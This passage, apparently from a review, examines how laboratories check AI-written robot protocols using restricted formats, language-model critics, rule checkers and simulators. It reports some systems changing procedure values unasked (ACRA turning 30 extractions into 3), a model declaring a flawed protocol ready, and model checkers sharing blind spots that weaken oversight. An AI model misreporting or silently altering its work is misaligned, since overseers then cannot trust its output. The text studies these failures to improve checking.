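| Vendor Python | Commands for one maker's equipment | Syntax and valid commands, usually in a simulator | The vendor | Very widely |
| SiLA 2 | Commands and readings that an instrument offers | Whether a command exists and its values have the right type | The SiLA consortium | Some instrument and laboratory-software makers |

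Reliable figures on adoption are hard to find. The Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening publishes a table, *Hardware Standards*, with ratings for adoption, maturity and vendor support, but visitors to the site supply the ratings. XDL has spread at least somewhat beyond Glasgow. *Reviewing the results of automated conversion of structured organic synthesis procedures* (Machi, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025), from Hokkaido University, describes a tool for people who check automatic translations into XDL.

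Canty and Abolhasani doubt that instrument makers will settle on one interface, because makers compete by adding features and have to rewrite existing code when an interface changes. Canty and Abolhasani would rather have complete documentation for each instrument. For a laboratory choosing a format now, the equipment will probably determine most of the choice, but the laboratory must still decide how much freedom to allow within the format.

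### A small vocabulary or free code

XDL has a limited set of actions, such as adding, heating, stirring and waiting, so a laboratory can write safety rules for every one of them. In Python, a volume may be calculated from a file, a sensor reading or another program's output, so a checker may not be able to determine it until the robot is about to pump. Canty and Abolhasani describe a platform on which Python scripts can change the workflow while it runs. The scripts make the platform's language more expressive but also make the workflow opaque.

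A language with a small vocabulary can describe many reactions. Cronin's group has translated 103 published reactions into XDL and run 53 of them, with yields and purities similar to those in the literature. Some experiments are still difficult or impossible to describe. Canty and Abolhasani give the example of a language that can express a reaction and a distillation, but not a reactive distillation, in which both happen at once. XDL also began with batch chemistry, where each step finishes before the next starts, so continuous-flow processes are harder to describe.

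When the format cannot express an experiment, researchers tend to work around it. They may describe a step with the nearest available action, or attach Python code that the checker cannot read. Either workaround can be riskier than an unrestricted script, because the file still passes the checker.

Canty and Abolhasani discuss a compromise in which a language has several narrow operations, such as a transfer by pipette and a transfer by pump, instead of one general "transfer". Software can then warn about missing or incompatible equipment before the run. But someone has to validate, document and maintain a growing library of operations.

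Alampara and colleagues rate compiled automation high on safety and low on flexibility, and interpreted automation low on safety and high on flexibility. They rate both low on readiness for industry. These ratings are the reviewers' judgement, since nobody has compared accident rates.

Structure doesn't have to make an agent less capable. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) describes a computational chemistry agent that works through graphs of permitted steps, while ordinary software handles the data and the checks. On six university-level exercises, it performed better than the team's previous system of several cooperating agents, ran 4.5 times as fast, and had 80 percent lower model costs. The exercises involved only calculations. The new design also differed from the old one in several ways, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gain.

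### Conditional steps and Turing-complete XDL

A fixed list of steps creates its own safety problem because the robot keeps following it when something goes wrong. If the stirrer stops during the neutralisation, the pump keeps adding sodium hydroxide to a liquid that is no longer being mixed. XDL already had a loop that could, for instance, add acid one millilitre at a time until the mixture reached a set pH, but it had no general way to choose between steps.

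Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, added one. A new "Measure" step compares a sensor reading with a value and stores the answer, true or false, under a name. Any later step can then depend on that answer. In the neutralisation, the sodium hydroxide could go in as small portions, with a check before each:

```xml
<Measure step_id="too_warm" target="reactor" quantity="temperature"
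         comparison_value="40 °C" true_if="greater"/>
<Add vessel="reactor" reagent="sodium hydroxide" volume="25 mL"
     condition="not too_warm"/>
```

Error handling was a large part of the motivation. In the journal version, Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms without sensors are dangerous and describe "watchdog" routines for faults. If a temperature reading goes out of range, the routine pauses the run, restarts the temperature controller and tests it again. If the fault remains, it alerts the operator. A watchdog written in XDL is useful, but it stops working if the computer running the XDL program crashes, so it isn't an interlock.

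Adding conditions and loops made XDL Turing complete, which means it can express any computation an ordinary computer can perform, given enough time and memory. The team showed this by building a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Vials of coloured liquid served as the tape, and a camera read the colours. With three pumps and five valves, the machine added 5 and 3 by filling and emptying vials.

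This freedom makes programs harder to check in advance. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to practically any question about what a program does, including whether it ever heats the reactor above 60 °C. Any checker must therefore reject some safe programs, accept some unsafe ones, or sometimes give no answer.

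Gahler and colleagues acknowledge that XDL inherits this limit, but they expect it to matter less in chemistry because reactions eventually finish and software can detect when they do. However, a program can keep running after the reaction has finished. If a loop adds sodium hydroxide until the pH probe reads 7, and the probe is stuck at 3, the pump will continue after the acid is neutralized, until the bottle is empty or the reactor overflows. The time-outs that Gahler and colleagues also propose would stop the pump, as would a limit on the number of repeats.

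Turing's result applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real platform has a finite number of vessels, so a checker could in theory go through every possible state. In practice there are far too many. According to the preprint, its demonstration with coloured liquids has 78 million possible states per step. Even a program without loops can take 1,024 different paths if it branches on ten independent yes-or-no measurements, and a test run follows only one of them.

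A laboratory can still check the programs it uses if it is willing to reject those it cannot analyse. It might require every loop to have a maximum number of repeats and every addition to have a maximum volume. A checker can then confirm by multiplication that twenty additions of at most 25 millilitres each will not exceed 500 millilitres in total, whatever the probe reads. Some safe programs will fail this check and need rewriting or review by a person.

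### Free conversation, restricted execution

A researcher who talks to a language model may not want to think about loops or notation. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for such users. They can discuss anything with the model, but the software runs a request only if all of it fits a schema, a fixed form that lists the required fields, their types and the allowed values. If something is missing or out of range, the model has to ask the user about it.

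A schema for the neutralisation might have fields for the vessel, the two volumes and the two concentrations. If the researcher says "do it again at half the scale", the model changes the two volumes and the software checks the form again. The researcher can see exactly what changed between the runs. If the researcher asks to warm the acid first and no form has a field for heating, the system cannot do it.

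Every action has to go through the form. Strickland and colleagues call a system "schema-described" if it uses forms but also permits actions that bypass them. An agent with a carefully checked pumping tool would fall into this group if it could also run its own Python code, because that code could send commands to the pump without using the tool.

Many AI systems already check individual tool calls in this way. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) describes tools that reject any call breaking the schema and otherwise run the same procedure every time, whichever model made the call. Strickland and colleagues want to check the whole workflow as well, because steps that are valid on their own may not work together. In their example, one step loads a dataset and the next trains a model on columns the dataset doesn't contain. A laboratory equivalent would be a valid instruction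 to measure pH in a vessel that no earlier step has filled.

The case for the design rests on interviews and a comparison of existing systems. Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from industrial research, who wanted both easy conversation and repeatable execution. They then had three language models score 20 systems from 1 to 5 on each quality, in 15 sessions. Only two systems, OpenAI's tool-calling interface and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate, scored at least 3.5 on both. The three models gave similar scores, but they could easily have made the same mistakes about a product.

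No one has yet measured how well the full design works, and a test version was still in development when the paper appeared. The paper is about computational workflows, not robots handling chemicals. Most of the team work at Intellegens, a company that sells machine-learning software, and they recruited the interviewees through its customers.

The paper describes several drawbacks of using forms. A system can run only what its forms cover, and forms are most likely to be missing for new research. Answering questions before every run can also become tedious. A correctly completed form may still describe bad science, and registering a dangerous tool does not make it safe. The 5 mol/L typing error would pass in this format too, unless the form sets a maximum below that value.

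*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) restricts the model further, to producing a structured statement of what the researcher wants. Ordinary code then generates the workflow from that statement. Experts write the domain knowledge in separate documents that others can inspect. The model therefore cannot invent a step, but it can still misunderstand the request and fill in the wrong goal.

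Both designs shift much of the responsibility to the people who write the forms and the code behind them. Strickland and colleagues treat who may publish, review and retire a tool as a matter of policy. In a chemistry laboratory, anyone who can edit the neutralisation form can remove the protection against the typing error for every later run by raising the maximum concentration from 1 to 10 mol/L.

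## Checking that the machine version matches the written procedure

A form or a syntax checker checks only the file that the robot will run. Checking that the file still describes the chemist's experiment requires comparing it with the original text. Suppose the written procedure for the neutralisation is to add the sodium hydroxide over half an hour with stirring, let the mixture cool to room temperature, and then check the pH. A file that leaves out the cooling would still pass, because its units, vessels and actions are all valid.

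A translation is faithful if the robot would do what the written procedure describes, but the run is correct only if the procedure is also right. If a misprint has changed 0.5 mol/L to 5 mol/L, a faithful translation copies the error. Several recent systems use a language model as a critic to compare the procedure with the robot's instruction file and list the differences.

### ACRA's parser, critic and simulation

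*Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes ACRA, a Glasgow system that turns published syntheses into XDL files and runs them. One agent extracts procedures from a paper, a second looks for gaps in them, a third writes the XDL and a fourth criticises it. All four use OpenAI's GPT-4o or its smaller version, both now old models.

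The second agent marked 427 of 717 procedures from ten publications as executable, 89 as general templates and 201 as incomplete. The team checked 39 procedures by hand and found that the agent had sorted only 67.5 percent of them correctly. Three-quarters of the errors came from ambiguous chemical names or references to a general method elsewhere in the paper. Marking an incomplete procedure as executable is the more dangerous error, because the translating agent then has to guess what is missing.

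Each XDL file goes through three checks:

1. A parser, which is an ordinary program, reports every syntax error at once, along with ill-defined units and missing equipment or reagents.
2. The critic compares the file with the written procedure and looks for steps that are missing or out of order.
3. A simulation matches the file to a particular Chemputer or Opentrons liquid handler and runs the commands in software. It catches settings that the equipment can't reach, such as a temperature or stirring speed outside its range.

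The errors go back to the translating agent, which has up to six rounds to produce a file that passes. In the neutralisation, the critic is the only check likely to detect the missing cooling step.

The team tried this on 150 procedures. ACRA turned 149 of them (99.33 percent) into valid XDL, and 142 (94.67 percent) also passed the critic and the simulation. These are ACRA's own checks, so some of the files that passed may still be wrong. In a separate benchmark of eight procedures, the team assessed the translations themselves and found that the critic improved the results.

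Pagel and colleagues write that the checks on a translated procedure "do not guarantee its completeness or accuracy". Elsewhere they describe the files that passed as accurate, but one of their examples supports the more cautious statement. In a test, they removed ACRA's reference data, including its table of boiling points. ACRA then produced a file that passed all three checks but set too high a temperature for refluxing a methanol solution. Refluxing means boiling a liquid while a condenser returns the vapour to the flask, and methanol vapour is flammable. The file probably passed because the written procedure gave no temperature for the critic to compare, and the heater could reach the one ACRA chose.

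The reference data and earlier translations helped overall. With them, 93.3 percent of 75 procedures passed every check, compared with 85.3 percent without them.

### Six syntheses and four changed instructions

The team ran six of ACRA's translations on real equipment, four on a Chemputer and two on an Opentrons robot. Five made the intended product. The sixth, for a sugar compound from a research article, produced no reaction. It failed again when a chemist repeated it, following the published text closely, so the team classified the procedure as not reproducible. Six syntheses chosen as demonstrations can't establish a success rate, but they show how much is left to the translator.

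| Written instruction | What ACRA put in the file |
|---|---|
| Add a solution dropwise | Transfer it over 10 minutes |
| Adjust the pH | Add an estimated volume, because the platform had no pH control |
| Lift the flask halfway out of the hot oil bath | Lower the temperature from 65 to 50 °C |
| Extract the product 30 times | Extract it 3 times |

The second change could matter a good deal in a neutralisation. If the acid is stronger than ACRA assumed, a fixed volume of alkali leaves the mixture acidic, and the file has no step that would detect this. ACRA did label this step as one it could not carry out precisely, so a reviewer would know to check it.

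ACRA made the last change in the sugar synthesis without being told to correct the text. Thirty extractions is almost certainly a misprint, and the change probably didn't cause the failure, since extraction comes after the reaction. But a system that corrects unusual numbers may also change one that the author intended, such as a very slow addition rate chosen to control heat. A critic may accept that change if it and the translator treat the same values as unusual.

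A reviewer can catch this only if the system records its choices. The survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that software for translating protocols output additional information with the finished protocol, including the values the software filled in, the alternatives it rejected, the conditions that must hold before the run, the safety authorisation and any errors. It also recommends that laboratories measure what actually happened separately from what the software commanded.

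### Repairing the text first

ACRA mostly treats the published text as the standard. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the text as possibly faulty and tries to repair it before translating it. A language model first marks suspicious passages and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. A further check compares the new version with the original to confirm that the defect is gone and the rest is intact. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, LabCompiler marks the protocol as unresolved and does not automate it. It leaves an ambiguity to a person when the available evidence can't settle it, and it records every accepted change and the reason for it.

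Next, LabCompiler turns the repaired text into a graph of operations, materials and their dependencies. The graph doesn't specify equipment. It links each operation to the sentence it came from and leaves a number blank if the text doesn't give one. LabCompiler then applies fixed rules to rewrite the graph using 26 standard actions. For example, "add dye to every occupied well" becomes 17 separate transfers on a plate with 17 occupied wells.

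LabCompiler chooses equipment only after that. It groups related actions and assigns each group to one of 45 devices, or to a person if no device can do the work. It writes code for the device and checks that code against the device's limits, using a simulator where one exists. Separating these stages makes it easier to tell which one introduced an error.

To test the repairs, the team planted one defect in each of 2,000 correct protocols. They also collected 259 protocols with natural errors from teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition, and had experts correct them. Each system had to name the type of defect and repair it. A full repair scored 2, a partial one 1 and a failed one 0. The team then rescaled these scores to a maximum of 100. The table gives results for the planted defects, with the first column averaged over the four types.

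| System | Defect type named (%) | Repair: missing step | Repair: vague instruction | Repair: wrong value or reagent | Repair: steps that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 63.9 | 72.4 |
| LabCompiler | 66.9 | 39.1 | 30.6 | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 38.9 | 25.3 | 61.2 | 56.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2 | 39.3 | 30.5 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
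| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 39.0 | 26.8 | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 54.8 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.8 | 36.4 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.8 | 37.3 | 23.7 | 35.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.3 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 44.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44.5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 29.0 | 39.9 |

LabCompiler does much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, which is the fairest comparison because LabCompiler runs on that model. It does only slightly better than the best alternatives. Averaged over the four defect types, LabCompiler without its memory has a repair score of 46.9, compared with 46.8 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The memory, a set of lessons that LabCompiler drew from 400 corrected examples with the same four types of defect, raises the average to 54.0. On the iGEM protocols, LabCompiler scored 45.8 without the memory and 55.5 with it.

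GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the defect in about 80 percent of the protocols with a missing step, but its repair score for them was only 39. Models seem to detect a missing step much more often than they can restore it correctly. Every test protocol contained a defect, so the scores don't show how often a system would make unnecessary changes to a sound one.

For the later stages, experts divided 100 protocols into 643 pieces of work, 376 of them suitable for a machine. LabCompiler sent 74.7 percent of the pieces to a suitable device or person, compared with 63.2 percent for the best general models. It produced code that passed the device's checks for 63.3 percent of the machine pieces, compared with 50.4 percent for the best general models. Its code scored 53.8 out of 100 for fidelity to the intended experiment, and theirs scored 46.4.

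The fidelity score reflects both code that doesn't work and code that doesn't match the written procedure, because a piece with no working code scores zero. If every piece that failed the device's checks scored zero, the rest averaged about 85. Code that passes the checks can therefore still differ from the procedure.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the repair and fidelity scores, although Gemini was also one of the systems under test. Experts rescored 30 percent of the answers, and their averages differed from the models' by less than two points. This is only partly reassuring, because averages can agree even when individual scores don't. All the protocols were biological, and the team didn't run any of the results in a laboratory. Li and colleagues also point out that a "verified" protocol has only passed LabCompiler's own screening and may still be scientifically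 wrong.

### AutoLabs and self-checking

AutoLabs writes procedures for Big Kahuna, a liquid handler made by Unchained Labs, and has a language model check them before the user sees them. Guided checks each look for one kind of error, such as inconsistent units, heating steps that are too short or chemicals on the wrong plate. In an unguided check, which can run up to five times, the model reads the whole conversation and the finished steps and looks for any mistake. Gihan Panapitiya, the lead author, told Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, that checking can repeat "until the system is confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors". The decision to stop checking therefore depends on the same kind of judgement that produced the errors.

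The team tested 20 arrangements of agents on five experiments, ten times each, and compared the output with procedures they wrote by hand. Guided checks made the list of steps more accurate, while unguided checks were better at correcting amounts. Unguided checks cut errors in amounts by more than half in most arrangements, but they split single additions of water into several unnecessary ones.

The choice of model mattered more than the checks. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, which reasons through a problem before answering, cut errors in amounts by 75 percent with a single agent and 83 percent with several. In one experiment the user asked for a compound supplied as a 1 percent solution, and GPT-4o calculated as if it were pure. Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent this kind of mistake: in another case the agent passed "ammonia" to a calculator instead of "28% ammonia", and the calculator used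 the wrong concentration.

Self-checks are also weak at catching missing steps that the request didn't mention. When the description of an experiment didn't specify that the plate should cool to 25 °C after heating, AutoLabs left that step out about half the time, compared with almost never when the description included it.

A systems engineer who knew the robot well worked through all five experiments with the AutoLabs system. The results improved in most of them, but the engineer overlooked missing stirring commands, an unnecessary delay, and cap settings on the wrong plates in an experiment that heated its samples to 80 °C. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, results were worse with help from people without chemistry training than with no human help. *AutoLabs* therefore suggests that experts concentrate on the overall design and leave details to automatic checks. It acknowledges,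 however, that the system so far keeps most of its equipment limits in the model's written instructions, which can't guarantee that the model will follow them. Mostly rule-based code converts the approved steps into the robot's file.

All five experiments ran in the robot's simulation mode, but the team physically carried out only the first two, a set of calibration samples and a set of electrolyte solutions. These involve only mixing, plus gentle warming for the electrolyte solutions. The other three experiments, which the team only simulated, are chemical syntheses.

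### A second model as the checker

In some AutoLabs setups, o3-mini both wrote the procedure and reviewed it. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer. In this system, one model turns the text into structured steps, and fixed rules expand these into commands for the robot. An instruction to wash a plate four times becomes 34 commands. A second model then checks the commands against the text for missing steps, wrong numbers and wrong order. If it reports a problem, the first model tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

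The team paired each of seven translating models with each of three checking models, and gave every pair 30 protocols for ELISA, a common antibody test done in small wells. They measured accuracy as the share of settings and commands that matched an expert version, with a penalty for extra ones. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 approved too much, so their checking barely improved any translator's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected more often and explained what was wrong. Its feedback raised the accuracy of two mid-sized translators from about 40 percent to between 70 and 80 percent.

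Even the strict checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, approved bad translations. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest translator, averaged about 13 percent accuracy after all its attempts, yet the checker eventually approved about 40 percent of its protocols. If every rejected protocol had scored zero, the approved ones would still have averaged only about 33 percent. The measure penalizes small differences heavily, but the checker's approval clearly didn't mean that a translation was accurate.

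Choi and colleagues also report that models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, but their data can't really settle that question. GPT-5's translations were 99.8 percent accurate before any checking, so it had almost no errors to find, and Llama 4 Maverick checked every model's work poorly, including its own. The results do support the team's other conclusion, that a checker has to be critical as well as a different model from the one that wrote the translation.

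The fixed rules were a clearer success. GPT-5 was faster and more accurate when it wrote structured steps, which the rules converted into commands, than when it wrote the robot's commands directly. The team also ran two procedures on their robot, a simple dispensing task and a dye-based protein measurement. Both had passed the checker at the first attempt, so the physical runs didn't test a procedure that the checker had helped to correct.

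### Blind spots that models share

A second checker helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Choi and colleagues attribute their result partly to this, arguing that models with different training don't share the same error patterns. Other research gives reason to doubt that. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

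Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect for models that judge which of two answers is better. They calculated how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Five small open models, each run with two prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies barely helped,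 since leading models from different providers were about as correlated as Google's models were with each other.

Suppose two critics each miss 8 percent of faulty translations. If their errors are independent, both miss about 6 in 1,000 (0.08 × 0.08). If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 48 in 1,000. One critic alone would miss 80, so the second still helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

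These correlations come from judging written answers and may differ for chemical procedures. A laboratory can measure the correlation between its own critics by planting known faults in its translations and counting how often both critics miss the same one. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. In their tests, adding weaker models to the strong ones gave more independent votes, but on one dataset the mixed group's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models alone (91.5 against 93.3 percent).

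### A faithful copy of a faulty procedure

Critics can find missing steps well when they have a complete text to compare with the file, as ACRA's critic did. In LabCompiler's test, the steps were missing from the text itself, so the model had to know enough biology to supply them. Repeated checking raised the repair score by 10.4 points for steps that contradicted each other, but by only 1.7 points for missing steps. Unlike a contradiction, a missing quench may leave no evidence in the text.

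The misprinted neutralisation shows the same limit. If the text and the file both give the sodium hydroxide concentration as 5 mol/L, a critic that compares them will correctly report no difference, and so will any additional critics. A repair system might notice the error if another sentence in the text mentions 0.5 mol/L. If the text is wrong throughout, the system needs information from outside the text to find the error.

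Explicit rules can provide part of this check. *AEGIS* (2026) checks protocols for liquid handlers against rules for each type of laboratory test, to separate a correct protocol from a "merely-compiling one". One rule requires a mixing step after each dilution in a series, and another requires a fresh pipette tip between a sample that contains DNA and a control that should contain none. People can read and dispute these rules, which apply even when the original author forgot the step. *BioMARS* (2025) also pairs a language model that writes code with a rule-based checker, but that checker mainly examines the commands and their settings.

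*BioPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge biological protocols, find the faulty step and name the error. This model may catch faults that nobody has written a rule for. But language models helped create its training labels, so it could miss some of the same errors they do. Experts independently reviewed only part of the data.

With the misprint, the file for the neutralisation supplies ten times as many moles of sodium hydroxide as of acid. If someone specifies that the aim is to neutralise the acid, a program can reject the procedure because the two amounts differ, even though the file matches the text exactly. The aim has to be specified because an experiment meant to produce an alkaline solution could use the same amounts.

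## Rehearsing the procedure in simulation

A file of robot commands can match both the written procedure and the chemist's aim and still fail on the equipment, for instance because an arm can't reach a vessel. Running the commands in a simulator exposes some of these failures before anything breaks. Some simulators only step through the commands, while others compute how an arm moves or how a liquid warms, so a laboratory needs to know what its simulator leaves out.

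### What a simulated run computes

| What the simulator computes | Data it needs | An error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and deck positions | Each instrument's range, and what stands where | The file asks for a stirring speed that the stirrer can't reach. |
| Liquid volumes | Starting volume and capacity of every vessel | A litre of liquid goes into a 750-millilitre reactor. |
| Arm movement and collisions | Shape and position of every object, and the robot's joints | The arm pushes a plate against a closed lid. |
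| Temperature over time | Mass and heat capacity of the contents, heater strength, heat losses | The water is still at 40 °C when a step that needs 60 °C begins. |
| Reaction behaviour | Which reactions can occur, and how fast | The sodium hydroxide goes into the wrong vessel and never meets the acid. |

A command simulator that also includes the duration of each task can check the timetable. Agilent's *Simulating the protocol run*, a help page for its automation software, describes a virtual run in which no robot moves. The run can reveal a deadlock, where two jobs each wait for something the other is using, or plates that spend unequal times at a step where conditions should be identical. It can also cover several protocols at once, which helps when two experiments need the same pH probe.

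Volume simulators track liquid by adding and subtracting the amount each command should move. Opentrons' *Protocol Visualization* shows the liquid and labware on the deck at each step, without a connection to the robot. Opentrons (2026) has since announced a version for its Flex robot, partly for AI-written protocols. The robot may move a different amount from the one simulated if the liquid is thick or contains bubbles. In *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows* (Demaitre, 2026), the company's chief executive, James Atwood, says that many problems become visible only in physical experiments.

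A warning about volume may not stop the run. Opentrons' Protocol Designer lets a user save and run a protocol with unresolved warnings, and the robot will dispense the full amount even if the well overflows. Opentrons recommends resolving every warning first, but a laboratory that wants an overflow warning to block a run has to enforce that itself.

Simulating an arm takes more preparation, because someone has to describe the shape and position of everything it could hit. *LabBuilder* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to whole simulated rooms. The software tests whether objects overlap, whether a robot can travel between the places a protocol uses, and whether flammable reagents are kept apart. It does not check what happens when the robot mixes chemicals.

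Darvish, Sohal and colleagues (2026), in *MATTERIX*, present a simulator that also covers temperature and some reactions. It calculates temperature from an energy balance:

m × C × dT/dt = total heat flowing into the object each second

Here m is the object's mass, C is its heat capacity and dT/dt is how fast its temperature rises. The object can gain heat from a heater, from objects it touches and from the air, and any heat it loses counts as negative. A litre of water with a net gain of 400 joules a second warms by about 6 °C a minute. If the record lists a litre but the beaker holds only a quarter of a litre, the same heat warms the water by about 23 °C a minute, so a wrong volume in the record also makes the predicted temperature wrong.

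For a reaction, a chemist tells MATTERIX which substances react and what they form. The simulator then calculates the speed from their concentrations and a rate constant, k, which rises with temperature:

k = A × exp(−Ea / (R × T))

T is the absolute temperature, R is a physical constant, Ea is the energy barrier the molecules have to overcome, and A sets the overall scale of the rate. Darvish and colleagues use chemists' estimates for A and Ea. They use the results to confirm that the expected reaction happens somewhere in the workflow, and warn against treating the calculated concentrations as exact.

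### PRISM's loop from draft to robot

PRISM, developed at Argonne National Laboratory, runs a protocol only after a successful simulation. Hsu and colleagues released the preprint in January 2026, and *Digital Discovery* published the journal version in May.

One agent searches the web for a method, a second turns it into structured steps, a third criticises the steps and a fourth corrects them. A language model then translates the result into a file of robot commands. Argonne's control software, MADSci, checks that the file has every required field and that the robots and actions it lists exist.

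MADSci then sends the commands to a digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory. To build the twin, the team added solid surfaces and moving joints to computer drawings of the robots, measuring the real machines to place the joints correctly. MADSci works the same way with the real laboratory, except for the connection to the robots.

The simulated run stops if two objects collide unexpectedly, if a robot reaches for a plate that isn't there, or if a position is out of reach. The language model then receives a plain-English description of the error and revises the procedure file, and the simulation starts again. Once the file passes, a researcher checks that the procedure is scientifically sound before the real run.

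The main test was PCR, a method of copying DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Only GPT-5 wrote a valid file on the first attempt. The other five models left out the steps that open the heating machine and the plate reader before a plate is inserted, which on real equipment could have damaged the robot and the instrument. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on the second run because, after the simulator reported the mistake in one place, they corrected it everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the step in the error message and needed a third run.

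Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed on its third run, but its file left out the step of peeling the seal off the plate before the final measurement. The simulator had no check for this. A researcher noticed the missing step and told the model, which added it in a fourth version. This mistake would have spoiled the data, but a simulator that checks only movement would also miss an omitted quench.

All six models passed the other test, Cell Painting, on the first attempt. This procedure stains cells with several dyes and needs less coordination between robots. The team checked it only in simulation and with an expert because their laboratory lacked a plate washer and a suitable microscope.

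Every model therefore eventually produced a physically valid file, but the test covered only two procedures and had no reported repeats to show how consistent the models were. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may need fewer rounds. The comparison of the models' plans, before translation into commands, also favoured GPT-5. The reference answer for PCR was a plan that GPT-5 had written and a biologist had approved, although another plan could have been equally correct.

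Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a model could find such errors by rereading its own work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that left two plates in the plate reader at once. The model identified the conflict and moved the first plate to a transfer station, then found that this blocked the second plate and changed the plan again. It then reported that the protocol was ready, although the robot would still have pushed plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way. The test covered one model and one deliberately difficult case, but PRISM's simulator can detect the errors that remained.

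The team then ran a PCR protocol on the real robots without human intervention. The DNA samples gave a strong signal and the controls did not, consistent with a scientist's results by hand. Hsu and colleagues don't report how often a protocol passed the simulation and then failed on the robots, or how often the simulator reported an error in a sound protocol. A laboratory copying the design would have to measure both rates.

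### CLAIRify's checks and its spill-avoiding arm

CLAIRify, a 2023 system, combined checks on procedures written in XDL with a planner for the robot's movements. GPT-3.5 wrote a draft, and a fixed program then looked for forbidden actions, missing settings, and vessels or reagents that the laboratory didn't have. If the program found errors, GPT-3.5 received the draft with a list of them and tried again, up to ten times.

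With this loop, CLAIRify produced a plan for 97 percent of 108 research procedures, compared with 85 percent for SynthReader, an older rule-based translator. Chemists preferred CLAIRify's version 75 times and SynthReader's 13 times, and rated the other 20 about equal. CLAIRify also produced plans for all 42 procedures in a set of kitchen and classroom experiments. The plans still contained errors that the checker allowed. Some reused a vessel without washing it, and when a procedure gave no volume for a washing liquid, the model tended to write 0 millilitres.

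The planner turned each XDL step into actions for picking up, moving, placing and pouring. It searched for a sequence of actions and a path for the arm at the same time, and discarded any action without a collision-free path. While the arm carried an open beaker, the planner kept the gripper nearly level, within about 6 degrees in the tests. That limit rules out many paths, so the team added an eighth joint to the seven-joint robot. The planner then found a solution in 97 percent of trials, up from 84 percent.

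The team saw no spills while the arm stayed within this limit at ordinary speeds with partly filled beakers. But the planner didn't simulate the liquid, so a beaker filled to the brim might spill even within the limit. The planner also relied on a printed marker to identify each vessel's contents. If someone filled the wrong beaker, the arm would carry the wrong liquid.

Following CLAIRify's plans, the real robot changed the colour of red cabbage juice with vinegar and baking soda, made lemonade, and measured how much salt dissolves in water with an error of about 7 percent. Pouring was difficult because the scale's reading arrived about three seconds late. In tests with water, a simple controller that slowed down as the weight approached the target missed it by 81 percent on average. Pouring in short bursts with pauses cut the error to 8 percent. A simulation with an instant scale would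 have greatly underestimated the simple controller's error.

Several of CLAIRify's developers later built ORGANA, which plans its movements during the physical run, and then MATTERIX, which lets them rehearse a workflow in simulation before the physical run.

### When the real bench differs from the model

MATTERIX provides some of the few published comparisons between simulated and real runs. In ten tests of pouring water from a beaker, the real robot transferred 59.6 ± 7.9 millilitres from a starting volume of about 102, and the simulated robot transferred 61.3 ± 4.4 from 100. The averages are close, but the real amounts varied almost twice as much. A laboratory relying on the simulation would underestimate how often a pour goes well over the average.

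Darvish and colleagues also compared simulated and real versions of a school demonstration in which hydrogen peroxide turns a mixture of iodide and starch dark blue. The reaction was faster in the simulation than in the beaker. A procedure timed from that simulation could add the next reagent before the first had fully reacted.

In one pouring test, the beaker fell off the table in the simulation because the simulated table was the wrong size, while the real robot completed the task. Here the error caused a false alarm, but a simulated table larger than the real one could hide a fall. In a separate test, the real robot correctly picked up and placed a beaker in 9 of 12 attempts. The failures had several causes, including errors in locating the beaker by camera and size differences between the digital and real glassware.

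Darvish and colleagues show simulated temperature curves but no comparison with thermometer readings. There also seem to be no published error rates for the vendors' volume and scheduling simulators.

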